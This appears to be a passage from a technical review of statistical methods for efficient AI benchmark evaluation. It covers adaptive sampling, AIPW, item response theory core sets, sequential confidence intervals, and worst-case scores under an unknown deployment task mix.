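The best π is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error. For pass-or-fail tasks with accurate predictions, this size is √(f(1 − f)), so the rule is Neyman's allocation applied task by task.

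The guarantee holds only if the evaluators know each π exactly, no π is zero, and a task's own score doesn't influence its prediction or its chance of selection. The usual confidence intervals also rely on large samples, and a few tasks with tiny chances of selection can make them unreliable.

Confidence scores are often wrong, and a small π for a task with a large error inflates the variance. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrate this with a post-election survey, in which a poorly trained predictor made active sampling less precise than random sampling. Their remedy is to choose a point between the two:

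π(ρ) = (1 − ρ) π(active) + ρ π(uniform).

They estimate the size of the predictor's errors to find the ρ that would give the lowest variance. Because those estimates may also be wrong, they choose the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance over a set of possible mistakes, much as a minimax design does for curves. On the survey, this beat both random and active sampling. In large samples, the mixture is no worse than either one if the estimate of the best ρ becomes accurate. With a small budget, this is not guaranteed, and evaluators must still decide how large a mistake to guard against.

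### Bayesian designs with a wrong model

Bayesian experimental design starts with a probability distribution over the parameters of a working model and chooses each test to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. This method assumes that the working model is correct, so if the model is wrong, the method can direct tests away from the inputs that would reveal the mistake.

A straight line shows how. Let v(x) be the current variance of the line's height at task length x, and s² the noise in a single score, assumed constant and normally distributed. The expected information from a test at x is

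½ log(1 + v(x)/s²).

When the working model is a line, v(x) is always largest at one end of the range, so every test goes to the shortest or the longest tasks. As in the earlier examples, the fitted line is 15 points too low for the invented model's success rate on medium-length tasks. The design would never select a medium-length task, because under the working model their success rates are already the best known.

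Choosing the most informative tests can also be an inefficient way to estimate a score. In the experiment with the missing sevens, Kossen and colleagues tried a standard rule that selects the inputs most informative about the surrogate's parameters. The estimate improved slowly at first because the rule did not account for which of those uncertainties affected the model's average loss. Multiplying the uncertainty by the loss worked better. With either rule, the weighted estimator's variance became so high that it no longer beat random sampling.

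A more general remedy is to use the Bayesian model to choose the tests but not to determine the score. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) describe each question by a list of numbers v and each language model by a list u, and predict success with probability σ(u·v). They update u after each answer, favoring questions expected to be most informative about u early on and questions with uncertain results later. The final estimate uses an augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) formula, so it is unbiased even if these descriptions are wrong. When the predictions are good and complete results from older models are available, the gain in precision is equivalent to using four to five times as many random questions.

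They also spread 5% of the selection probability evenly over all questions by default, so no question can have more than 20 times the weight it would have in a random sample. For a deployment score, evaluators would instead spread that 5% according to Q and replace the equal question weights in the formula with deployment shares. Tests drawn from that 5% also help check whether the working model fits.

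### Stopping early

Evaluators may also want to stop testing as soon as the score is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval is designed to be computed once, after a fixed number of tests. Evaluators who check it after every test have many chances to stop when the interval happens to miss the true score.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluators stop. In one version, the evaluators start with a balance of one unit of imaginary money for each possible score and bet against that score on each result. These bets have no expected profit if the score is correct, so the balance for the true score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. At any time, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest score whose balance has not yet reached 20 units.

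Uneven selection slows this process. A question with a tiny chance of selection could produce an enormous weighted result, so the evaluators must keep every bet small enough to withstand such a result. In simulations, no selection rule was best in every setting, but uniform random sampling combined with betting was competitive in all of them. The intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the older models used to make the predictions. An evaluator who has little reason to trust such predictions can sample randomly within deployment strata with little loss of efficiency.

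## Do test sets chosen from old models' results work for new ones?

The predictions that make adaptive testing efficient are usually based on results from older models that were tested on the whole benchmark. Evaluators can also use those results to pick a small fixed set of questions, called a core set, and then estimate every later model's full score from its answers to that set. The older models are called source models, and the later ones are called target models. The shorter test appeals most to developers, who may want to run dozens of benchmarks at many points during training.

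### How a few answers predict a full score

The anchor points method, which Vivek and colleagues proposed in 2024, clusters questions by which source models got them right. It tests the target model only on the most central question in each cluster and weights that result by the cluster's size. If a cluster holds 40 of a benchmark's 500 questions, its central question determines 8% of the score. The score is accurate if the target, like the source models, tends to pass or fail the questions in a cluster together.

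Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It gives each model a single ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and the discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Evaluators fit the curves to the source models' results, then keep the curves fixed. They estimate a target model's ability from its answers to a few questions and use the formula to predict its results on the rest. tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method by Maia Polo and colleagues, averages these predictions with an estimate from anchor points, a combination known as gp-IRT.

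Regression skips the theory of questions and learns directly how core-set answers relate to the full score:

predicted score = w₀ + Σ wⱼyⱼ.

Here yⱼ is the target's result on core question j, and the source models' results determine the weights. A version called ridge regression penalizes large weights, which keeps the fit stable when there are few source models.

Item response theory (IRT) needs the most data. According to *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), reliable IRT estimates take hundreds or even thousands of source models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks have fewer test takers and far more questions than the human exams for which statisticians developed the usual fitting methods. The models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered.

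### Choosing the most informative questions

Under IRT, a question's Fisher information measures how much it helps to pin down a model's ability:

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p).

The variance of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information of the questions asked. With a discrimination of 2, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability has an information of 1. A question two units harder has an information of 0.07, so about 14 of them provide as much information as one matched question.

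*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to adapt the test to each model. After every answer, the procedure updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the remaining question with the most information at that estimate. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same rule to safety benchmarks.

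Hofmann and colleagues fitted item response theory (IRT) curves to 102 models' results on each of six benchmarks, then tested six other models using versions saved during training. They measured how closely a model's rank on one benchmark matched its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much its scores jumped between successive versions.

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Jumps, 10 questions | Jumps, 500 questions |
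|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, adaptive selection more than halved the jumps but hardly changed the rank error. It also picked fewer mislabeled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 questions from the knowledge test MMLU contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive set.

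Choosing the most informative questions minimizes variance if the fitted curves are right. But like testing a straight line only at its two ends, it can miss evidence that the assumed shape is wrong. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are on mathematics and half on law. Older models did equally well on both, but the mathematics questions are slightly better at separating strong models from weak ones, so the most informative test consists entirely of mathematics. A new model that passes 88% of the mathematics questions and 50% of the law questions would get a predicted score of about 88%, although its true score is 69%.

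Evaluators can check whether a model's answers fit the curves by using person-fit statistics, a standard way to flag test takers with unlikely patterns of answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models and more than 5,000 safety questions, uses this method. But no statistic can detect a weakness in law from a test that contains only mathematics questions. Evaluators who use adaptive tests should therefore set a minimum number of questions for each subject or draw some questions at random.

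Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with testing stronger models. Questions that no source model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data show only that they are hard. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon moves to these questions and cannot tell them apart by difficulty. They recommend regularly updating the curves with newer models' results. Their experiments covered models in training and did not set out to test models stronger than the 102 source models.

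### Similar models and stronger ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the most thorough test of core sets in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. Each method could use a target model's results on 50 questions to estimate its score on the full benchmark. They measured the average gap between the estimated and true scores, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

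In one experiment, a random 75% of the models were the sources and the rest were the targets, so the two groups were alike. In the other, the weakest half of the models were the sources and the strongest 30% were the targets. The second setup is closer to how developers use benchmarks, since a new model is often better than those before it. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

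| Method | Similar targets | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random core sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar target models, fitting a regression to a random set of questions reduced the error by an average of 37% across the benchmarks. Searching through 10,000 core sets for the best one increased the average reduction only to 42%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that the choice of questions matters much less than learning how the answers relate to the full score.

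With stronger targets and 50 questions, the same regression had an error of 13.6 points, about three times the plain average's 4.6. With 200 questions, the regression's error fell only to 11.1 points, while the plain average's fell to 2.0, so the regression's error is mostly bias. Only AIPW, the estimator from the previous section that corrects predictions with the target's own results, beat the plain average overall, doing so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

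Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also report that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their averages support this for stronger targets, where the best method with 50 questions had an error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 for 100 random questions. Their averages contradict it for similar targets, where regression on 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100.

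### A shift in the population of models

In earlier sections, the mix of tasks changed between test and deployment. Here the questions stay the same, but the population of models changes. The regression estimates the average full score of *source* models that gave a particular set of answers to the core questions, but a stronger model can give the same answers and have a different full score.

In the invented example, the benchmark is 80% short tasks and 20% long ones, and the new model passes 90% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, for a score of 80%. Suppose every source model failed every long task. Each source model's full score would then be 0.8 times its success rate on short tasks, so the regression would predict 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% for the new model instead of 80%.

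Including long tasks in the core set would not correct this. A random core set of 50 would have about ten long tasks, and the new model would pass about four of them. The regression gives these tasks zero weight because no source model passed any, so the four successes would not affect its estimate. The plain average includes them and is correct on average, with a standard error of 5.7 points.

Anchor points fail differently. All the long tasks have the same list of results, so they form a single cluster, and one long task determines 20% of the score. The estimate is about 92% if the new model passes that task and about 72% if it fails. The method still uses the new model's result on a long task, which may help explain why its error rose much less than the regression's in the experiments.

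Reweighting the source models to resemble the target can't help if none of them is as strong, because the two populations then do not overlap. AIPW avoids the problem by fitting its regression across questions instead of across models. It learns how the target's own results on the 50 questions relate to the source models' results on the same questions, predicts the untested ones, and corrects for the average error. The 50 questions are a random sample of the benchmark, so they represent the untested questions however unusual the target is. (The target's answers help to fit the predictions that they then correct, which can cause a small bias in small samples.)

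AIPW still works better when the source models are similar to the target, because its variance depends on how well their results predict the target's. On a large benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual results lowers the variance by up to 25% and the error by up to 13%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that error fell by 30% for similar targets and 13% for stronger ones. Adding about 15 random questions to the original 50 would achieve the same 13% reduction.

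To measure similarity directly, they compared how often two models both pass or both fail a question with how often they would by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each pass 80% of questions would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except plain random sampling tended to have larger errors for target models that were less similar to the source models. On the image benchmark ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images was more accurate on average than a plain random sample of 100, but the random sample was more accurate for the least similar models.

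### Better regression

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improve on random core sets by choosing questions whose results help predict the full score but overlap little with one another. They add questions one at a time, always picking the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. They then predict the full score using kernel ridge regression, which also considers pairs of answers, so passing two particular questions together can count for more than passing each separately.

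They tested the method on models similar to the source models, on model families absent from the source models, and on stronger models. The table gives average errors in percentage points, using 30 source models and core sets containing 10% of each benchmark.

| Target models | Bowyer and colleagues' method | Plain random average | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the sources | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
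| From a family absent from the sources | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Top 30%, with sources from the bottom 70% | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Top 30%, with sources from the bottom 50% | 10.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The method was as accurate on a new family of models but much less accurate on stronger models, even when the source models came from the whole range of scores just below them. With sources from the bottom half, it put 24% of pairs of stronger models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average. Its predictions tend to be too low for the best models and too high for the worst, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the core sets on models significantly better or worse than the sources.

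### Starting from old results and learning from the new model

Cordero Encinar and colleagues dispute the view that careful selection adds little. Their method, BayesAME, starts from the assumption that the target model will perform similarly on questions where the source models had similar results. It revises this assumption after each answer, chooses the next question to reduce uncertainty about the model's score on the full test set, and stops when the estimate is stable and precise enough.

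The researchers also tested BayesAME on models stronger than its source models. They used the ten best models on each benchmark as targets and removed the next 20% to create a gap between targets and sources. BayesAME had a lower error than the plain average on a random sample in all 12 comparisons. It reduced the error by 10–31% with pass-or-fail scores and by 29–50% with finer scores, usually the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Regression across models failed again, with 4 to 15 times the error of the plain average on pass-or-fail scores.

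With pass-or-fail scores, selecting questions accounted for less than half of the benefit. When many questions have identical results across the source models, BayesAME selects at random, and it did so in four of the six pass-or-fail comparisons. In the other two, active selection reduced the error by 5% and 9%. A version of AIPW with random questions came within 8% of BayesAME's error in all six. The error measure gives the most weight to large core sets, up to the whole benchmark, so these percentages may not apply to a test of 50 questions.

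The results are therefore compatible with those of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt. Older models' results can improve estimates for stronger models if the method relies increasingly on the new model's own answers. Careful selection of test questions helps most when evaluators can get finer-grained scores.

### Core sets with few or no earlier scores

A new benchmark has few earlier results to use in choosing a test set. With ten source models, many questions have identical lists of passes and failures, so clustering by results cannot separate them. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) clusters questions by the source models' internal states instead. Its method, RepCore, takes each source model's internal state at the end of its answer, compresses it to 32 numbers that help predict whether the answer is right, and averages these across the models. RepCore needs access to the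 internal states of the source models, but not those of the new models being tested.

With 50 questions, RepCore's average error was 4.5 points on reasoning problems, 3.2 on school mathematics and 4.0 on questions about images. Simply averaging scores on randomly chosen questions gave errors of 5.4, 3.7 and 5.3. Another method, gp-IRT, did about as well as RepCore, with errors of 4.5, 3.4 and 3.8. The researchers chose the ten source models at random in these experiments, so the results do not show how RepCore performs on models stronger than its sources.

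*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses less complete records, in which earlier models answered different questions. The paper proves its method is at least as efficient as methods limited to questions the models share. The proof does not guarantee a small error for a model unlike any of the earlier ones.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, select questions without any earlier scores. They convert each prompt and its reference answer to an embedding and choose the core set A that maximizes

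f(A) = Σᵢ maxⱼ wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between question i in the full collection and question j in the core set. Each question counts according to its closest match, so the chosen questions spread out over the whole collection.

Yao and colleagues tried this method on 35 recent benchmarks with over 61,000 prompts and 18 leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It preserved overall scores better than 12 other selection methods. They tuned one setting on 12 models and tested the result on the other six, rotating the groups, but did not reserve the strongest models for testing. The risk that the method works less well for stronger models is probably smaller here, since old scores affect only that setting.

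But similarly worded prompts can differ in difficulty. The method also gives every chosen prompt in a benchmark equal weight, even if one represents hundreds of others and another only a few. With 70 to 200 prompts spread over 35 benchmarks, each benchmark gets only two to six on average, which is too few for a useful score on any one of them. Because the prompts are not chosen at random, evaluators cannot use sampling theory to calculate an error bar.

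### When a core set is safe

A fixed core set is good for comparing versions of a model during training or testing variants of a model that is well within the range of the source models. The target's developer matters less than its ability, judging by Bowyer and colleagues' results. Evaluators should check that the source models include some at least as strong as the target, and that some of the source models correctly answered the kinds of question on which the target might improve.

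If evaluators are unsure whether a new model will be similar to the old ones or stronger, AIPW with random questions is the safer choice. In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's experiments, AIPW had 0.6 points more error than the best regression on similar models, but that regression had 8.8 points more error than AIPW on stronger ones. AIPW requires no more answers from the new model, and its estimate for a model expected to set a new record does not rely on old models' results being good predictors.

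Evaluators who already use a core set can check it by adding a random sample of questions from the rest of the benchmark. A small sample will catch only large errors. With 50 questions and a true score of 80%, for example, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. When a new model outperforms the source models, evaluators should run the full benchmark on it once and add its results to the source data so that the core set works for later models.

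Even an accurate core set reproduces only the benchmark score, which is 80% for the invented model, not the 55% it would achieve in deployment. Evaluators can fix this by weighting each source model's full results by the deployment shares and fitting the regression to those weighted scores. But the weighting also magnifies the error that arises when the source models all lack an ability the new model has. If they all failed every long task, the regression would predict 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% for the new model in deployment, an error of 28 points instead of the 8 points without weighting. A random sample drawn in deployment proportions avoids that error, and evaluators can still use the old models' results to make its estimate more precise through AIPW.

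## What if the deployment distribution is unknown?

Correcting a score for a change in task mix requires knowing each task's share of deployment use. The publisher of a public benchmark has thousands of users with different mixes, and a company about to launch a product has no usage logs yet. Both can consider many possible mixes for the deployment distribution Q and calculate how much the score would change between them.

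### How much the mix can matter

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested how much scores depend on the mix of prompts by giving prompts random weights. They used four benchmarks, covering logical inference (ANLI), likely continuations of everyday events (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail). On each benchmark, they ran 8 to 14 models from 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 1,005 to 1,221 prompts, then recalculated every score under 100,000 random weightings. Scores varied by up to 3 points on the news summaries and up to 10 on the other benchmarks. The top two models on ANLI traded places in about half of the weightings.

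Most of this movement is probably sampling noise. Random weights on 1,200 prompts largely cancel out. For a model that passes 80% of them, the weighted score has a standard deviation of √(0.16/1,201), or about 1.2 points. The highest and lowest of 100,000 draws from a bell curve are usually about nine standard deviations apart, or about 10 points here. The Bayesian bootstrap uses the same random weights to measure sampling error. The reversals on ANLI mainly show that the top two models were nearly tied.

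When the mix of prompts really changes, whole groups of prompts become more or less common together. If evaluators put random weights on 500 separate tasks in the invented example, the share of long tasks would stay within a few points of 20%, and the score would practically never fall to the true 0.55. If they weighted the two kinds of task at random instead, the share of long tasks could take any value, and the score could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. Ailem and colleagues also tried weighting clusters of prompts that models tended to pass or fail together, which moved some models by up to five places.

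Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each of the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 models. The leader changed in 38% of the weightings, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st in mathematics. But with so many models, a tiny difference in score can decide first place, so a change of leader may mean little to a user.

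Among smaller sets of models, reweighting tends to preserve clear leads but often reverses narrow ones. *NFTBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks involving NFTs, a type of digital collectible. It ranks 15 recent models under three weightings. The top three models were the same under each, but Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from fourth to sixth under one. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) recomputes rankings using only benchmark questions that show little sign of favoring particular model families. Overall rankings were stable, but on four benchmarks, 31–47% of the pairs that had been within a point of each other switched order. This was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random subsets of questions, so noise alone does not explain the switches.

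Searching for the most damaging change produces more dramatic results. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes on a popular chatbot ranking site changed which model came first. The lead was therefore narrow, but a real group of users is unlikely to differ from the rest by exactly those votes.

The effect on individual users can still be large. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed 135,634 votes on pairs of answers from 53 models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI development. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company that wants a mathematics tutor or a data assistant could therefore choose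 badly if it followed the overall ranking.

### The worst-case subpopulation

A guarantee that holds for every possible mix is often too weak to be useful. For the invented model, the guaranteed success rate is 0.40, its rate on long tasks alone. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider only subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the test distribution. A subpopulation can be any part of that distribution, such as all the long tasks plus some of the short ones, so evaluators don't have to define the groups in advance.

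To find the worst case, line up the inputs from the lowest success rate to the highest and average over the first share α:

worst-case score = (1/α) ∫₀^α m₍ₜ₎ dt,

where m₍ₜ₎ is the success rate at position t in the line, with t running from 0 to 1. In finance, this kind of average is known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

In the invented example with α = 0.5, long tasks fill the first 0.2 of the line and short tasks fill the next 0.3. The worst-case score is (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.70. For any α of at least 0.2, the worst-case score is 0.9 − 0.1/α.

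| Smallest share considered (α) | Long tasks in the worst subpopulation | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 70% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Choosing α amounts to setting a limit on the importance weights. A mix Q is a subpopulation with share α only if it fits inside the test distribution, which means that αQ(x) ≤ P(x) for every kind of input. Dividing by αP(x) gives

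Q(x)/P(x) ≤ 1/α.

In the invented example, long tasks have an importance weight of 3.5, so the worst case covers the true deployment mix only if α is at most 1/3.5, or about 0.29. Evaluators who chose an α of 0.5 would promise a score of at least 0.70, which is 15 points above the true deployment score.

Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the smallest group that matters. In their data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among those aged 50 or over makes up 5%. Evaluators can also work backwards from the lowest score they would accept. If a company needs a success rate of 60%, solving 0.9 − 0.1/α = 0.6 gives α = 1/3. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness. A company will find it easier to use the equivalent statement that the model meets the standard if long tasks make up no more than 60% of the work.

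### Estimating the worst case

The formula averages success rates, not individual results, so evaluators need to estimate the success rate for each kind of input. If they sorted individual results instead, all the failures would come first. A model that passed 80% of every kind of task would then have a worst-case score of zero at α = 0.2, even though its success rate would be 80% under any mix of those tasks.

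With a few large strata, they can use the average in each. With many attributes, such as length, subject and format together, Li and colleagues use a prediction model:

1. **Fit.** Split the scored tasks into parts. Set one part aside, and use the rest to fit a model that predicts success from the attributes.
2. **Select.** Predict success for the tasks in the part set aside, and average the lowest share α of the predictions.
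3. **Correct.** For those same tasks, add the average difference between the actual scores and the predictions.
4. **Repeat.** Set each part aside in turn, and average the estimates.

The correction matters because the group with the lowest score in noisy data is often lowest only by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 20 subjects with 25 tasks each, and a model's true pass rate is 80% in every subject. The lowest observed average would typically be about 64%. Scores not used in the fit do not have this bias.

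Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate has the usual large-sample precision even when the prediction model improves slowly as data are added. But the estimate gets noisier as α shrinks. With 500 tasks and α = 0.05, it depends mainly on about 25 tasks, so its standard error can reach 10 points.

They tested the method on four models that identify land use in satellite images. All four were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. The one based on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, had the lowest worst-case loss, although another model had the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, with 56% compared with 51–53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31–33%. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss would therefore have given the best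 accuracy on later images, without using any of them in the choice. This is encouraging, but it is a single choice among four models.

Evaluators of language models have applied the same kind of average to individual prompts. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm, compares models mainly by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts. Those prompts can differ from model to model, and unless evaluators run each prompt several times, some will fall in the worst 5% only by chance.

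*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) addresses a different risk, the worst runs of a multi-step AI workflow. Its method starts with a pilot, then allocates further tests to the steps whose uncertainty most affects the estimate for those runs. The result shows how badly an unlucky run can go, but not how much average performance would fall if users brought harder tasks.

### Dividing tests when any mix is possible

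Evaluators who don't know the deployment mix can choose their tests to minimize the largest standard error that any mix could produce. This is a minimax design like those for fitted curves, but it guards against unfavorable mixes instead of unfavorable curves.

Suppose a share r of n tests are long tasks and the deployment share of long tasks is q. The variance formula for strata then becomes

variance = (1 − q)² · 0.09/[(1 − r)n] + q² · 0.24/(rn).

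Here 0.09 and 0.24 are the variances of single scores on short and long tasks. As q varies, this expression is always largest at one end of the range, where deployment consists entirely of short tasks or entirely of long ones. Testing more long tasks lowers the variance at one end and raises it at the other, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

0.09/(1 − r) = 0.24/r.

The solution is r = 0.24/0.33, or 73% long tasks and 27% short ones. The worst-case variance is 0.33/n, so the standard error with 500 tests is 2.6 percentage points.

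| Test mix (short, long) | Standard error, all short | Standard error, 30% short and 70% long | Standard error, all long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 50%, 50% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 27%, 73% | 2.6 points | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 21%, 79% | 2.9 points | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |

The bottom row is the best allocation for the true deployment mix. In this example, evaluators who don't know the mix lose almost nothing by using the minimax allocation.

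*Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2015) gives the same rule for any number of strata, which is to test each stratum in proportion to the variance of its scores. The worst-case variance is then the sum of the strata's variances divided by n, so the same guarantee needs more tests when the tasks are divided more finely. With 20 strata, an 80% success rate in each and 500 tests, the worst-case standard error is 8 percentage points.

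The rule requires knowing the variances. Carpentier and colleagues estimate them during the test. Their simplest method starts with two tests in each stratum, then repeatedly tests the stratum with the largest value of

(estimated variance + safety margin)/(number of tests so far).

The margin shrinks as results accumulate. Without it, a stratum in which the model happened to pass the first two tasks would appear to have no variance, and the method would neglect it. With 500 tests, however, their formula makes the margin so large that the invented example would end up with a nearly even split, about 46% short tasks and 54% long ones. In *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026) cite a later method whose extra error, relative to the best allocation, shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for d strata, and they prove that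 in many settings no method can do much better.

For pass-or-fail tasks, a simple alternative is to run the same number of tests in every stratum. A pass-or-fail score has a variance of at most 0.25, so with 250 tests in each of two strata, the estimated overall success rate has a standard error of at most 3.2 percentage points for any deployment mix and any success rates. If evaluators know nothing about the success rates, no other split of the 500 tests gives a better guarantee.

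When the mix of short and long tasks is unknown, a single deployment score could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, and more tests would barely narrow that range. Information about the mix would help much more. Suppose the company takes a random sample of 100 requests from a trial with early users and sorts them into short and long, without grading any answers. The estimated share of long tasks then has a standard error of 4.6 points. Because the two success rates differ by 0.5, this contributes only 2.3 points of standard error to the score. Combined with the noise from 500 tests, the total standard error is about 3 points.

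Even rough knowledge of the deployment distribution helps. If the company is confident that long tasks will make up between 50% and 90% of the work, the score must lie between 0.45 and 0.65. The best allocation is then 14% short and 86% long tasks, with a worst-case standard error of 2.2 points.

### Where worst cases mislead

Choosing a model by its worst case can be too pessimistic. Suppose a rival to the invented model passes 50% of short tasks and 45% of long ones. Its worst-case score is 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the invented model. But the rival does better only if long tasks make up more than 89% of deployment. With the true mix, it would score about 0.47 and the invented model 0.55.

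A low worst-case score may also reflect hard tasks rather than a weak model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical prediction, notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients, which makes "worst case" hard to define. If no model can pass more than 45% of long tasks, 40% is a good result. Someone deciding whether to use AI at all needs the raw score, but someone comparing models learns more from how far each falls short of the best result in each stratum. The study's estimates were also imprecise because the groups it evaluated had few patients and few of the outcomes the models were meant to predict.

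The worst case also depends on which attributes evaluators use to divide the inputs. Suppose half of the long tasks are vague, and the model passes 20% of the vague ones and 60% of the rest. At α = 0.1, dividing by vagueness as well as length lowers the worst-case score from 0.40 to 0.20. At α = 0.5, the score stays at 0.70, because the worst subpopulation already includes all the long tasks. In the satellite study, adding land-use type to the attributes made every model's worst-case results much worse. Worst-case scores are comparable only if they use the same attributes, so evaluators should name the attributes whenever they report a worst case.

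In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) cluster questions for which a model assigns similar probabilities to the possible answers, and then measure how evenly the model's accuracy is spread across the clusters. They studied 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. When they removed questions from overrepresented clusters, scores on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, often changed substantially, while those on the reading test BoolQ were comparatively stable. This approach can reveal weaknesses that subject labels miss. But each model gets its own clusters, so one model's worst cluster may contain different questions from another's. Fixed clusters based on the text are more suitable for comparing models, and they showed a similar pattern across benchmarks.

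No choice of α covers a kind of input missing from the test, since its importance weight would be infinite. If 10% of deployment tasks are of an untested kind and the rest have a worst-case score of 0.55, the overall score could be as low as 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50, if the system fails every untested task. Evaluators can lower the worst-case score in this way if they have a rough idea of how common untested tasks are.

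### Reporting more than one score

A range over plausible mixes is easier to interpret than a worst-case score because users can check the assumption behind it, as in "between 45% and 65% if long tasks make up 50–90% of the work." The same calculation gives the mix at which a decision changes. If another model passes 75% of both short and long tasks, it is the better choice whenever long tasks exceed 30% of the work. A user who doesn't know whether the true share is 60% or 80% can still choose between the models, because the decision is the same at both shares.

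The mixes in the range should come from real uses. *NFTBench*'s three weightings are a useful check on its ranking, but they reflect different ways of averaging the groups of tasks, not the needs of three kinds of user. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes reporting a model's range of ranks across tasks, which distinguishes a consistently mediocre model from one that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. This range of ranks also helps predict the model's rank on a future task, if that task resembles those on the leaderboard.

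Evaluators can also assign probabilities to the mixes. The expected score is the score at the average mix, because the deployment score is linear in the shares. If every share of long tasks from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the invented model's expected score is 65%, with a 95% range of 41% to 89%. If the evaluators think the share is about 70% and almost certainly between 40% and 93%, the expected score is 55%, with a range of 44% to 70%. Neither calculation includes noise in the test scores.

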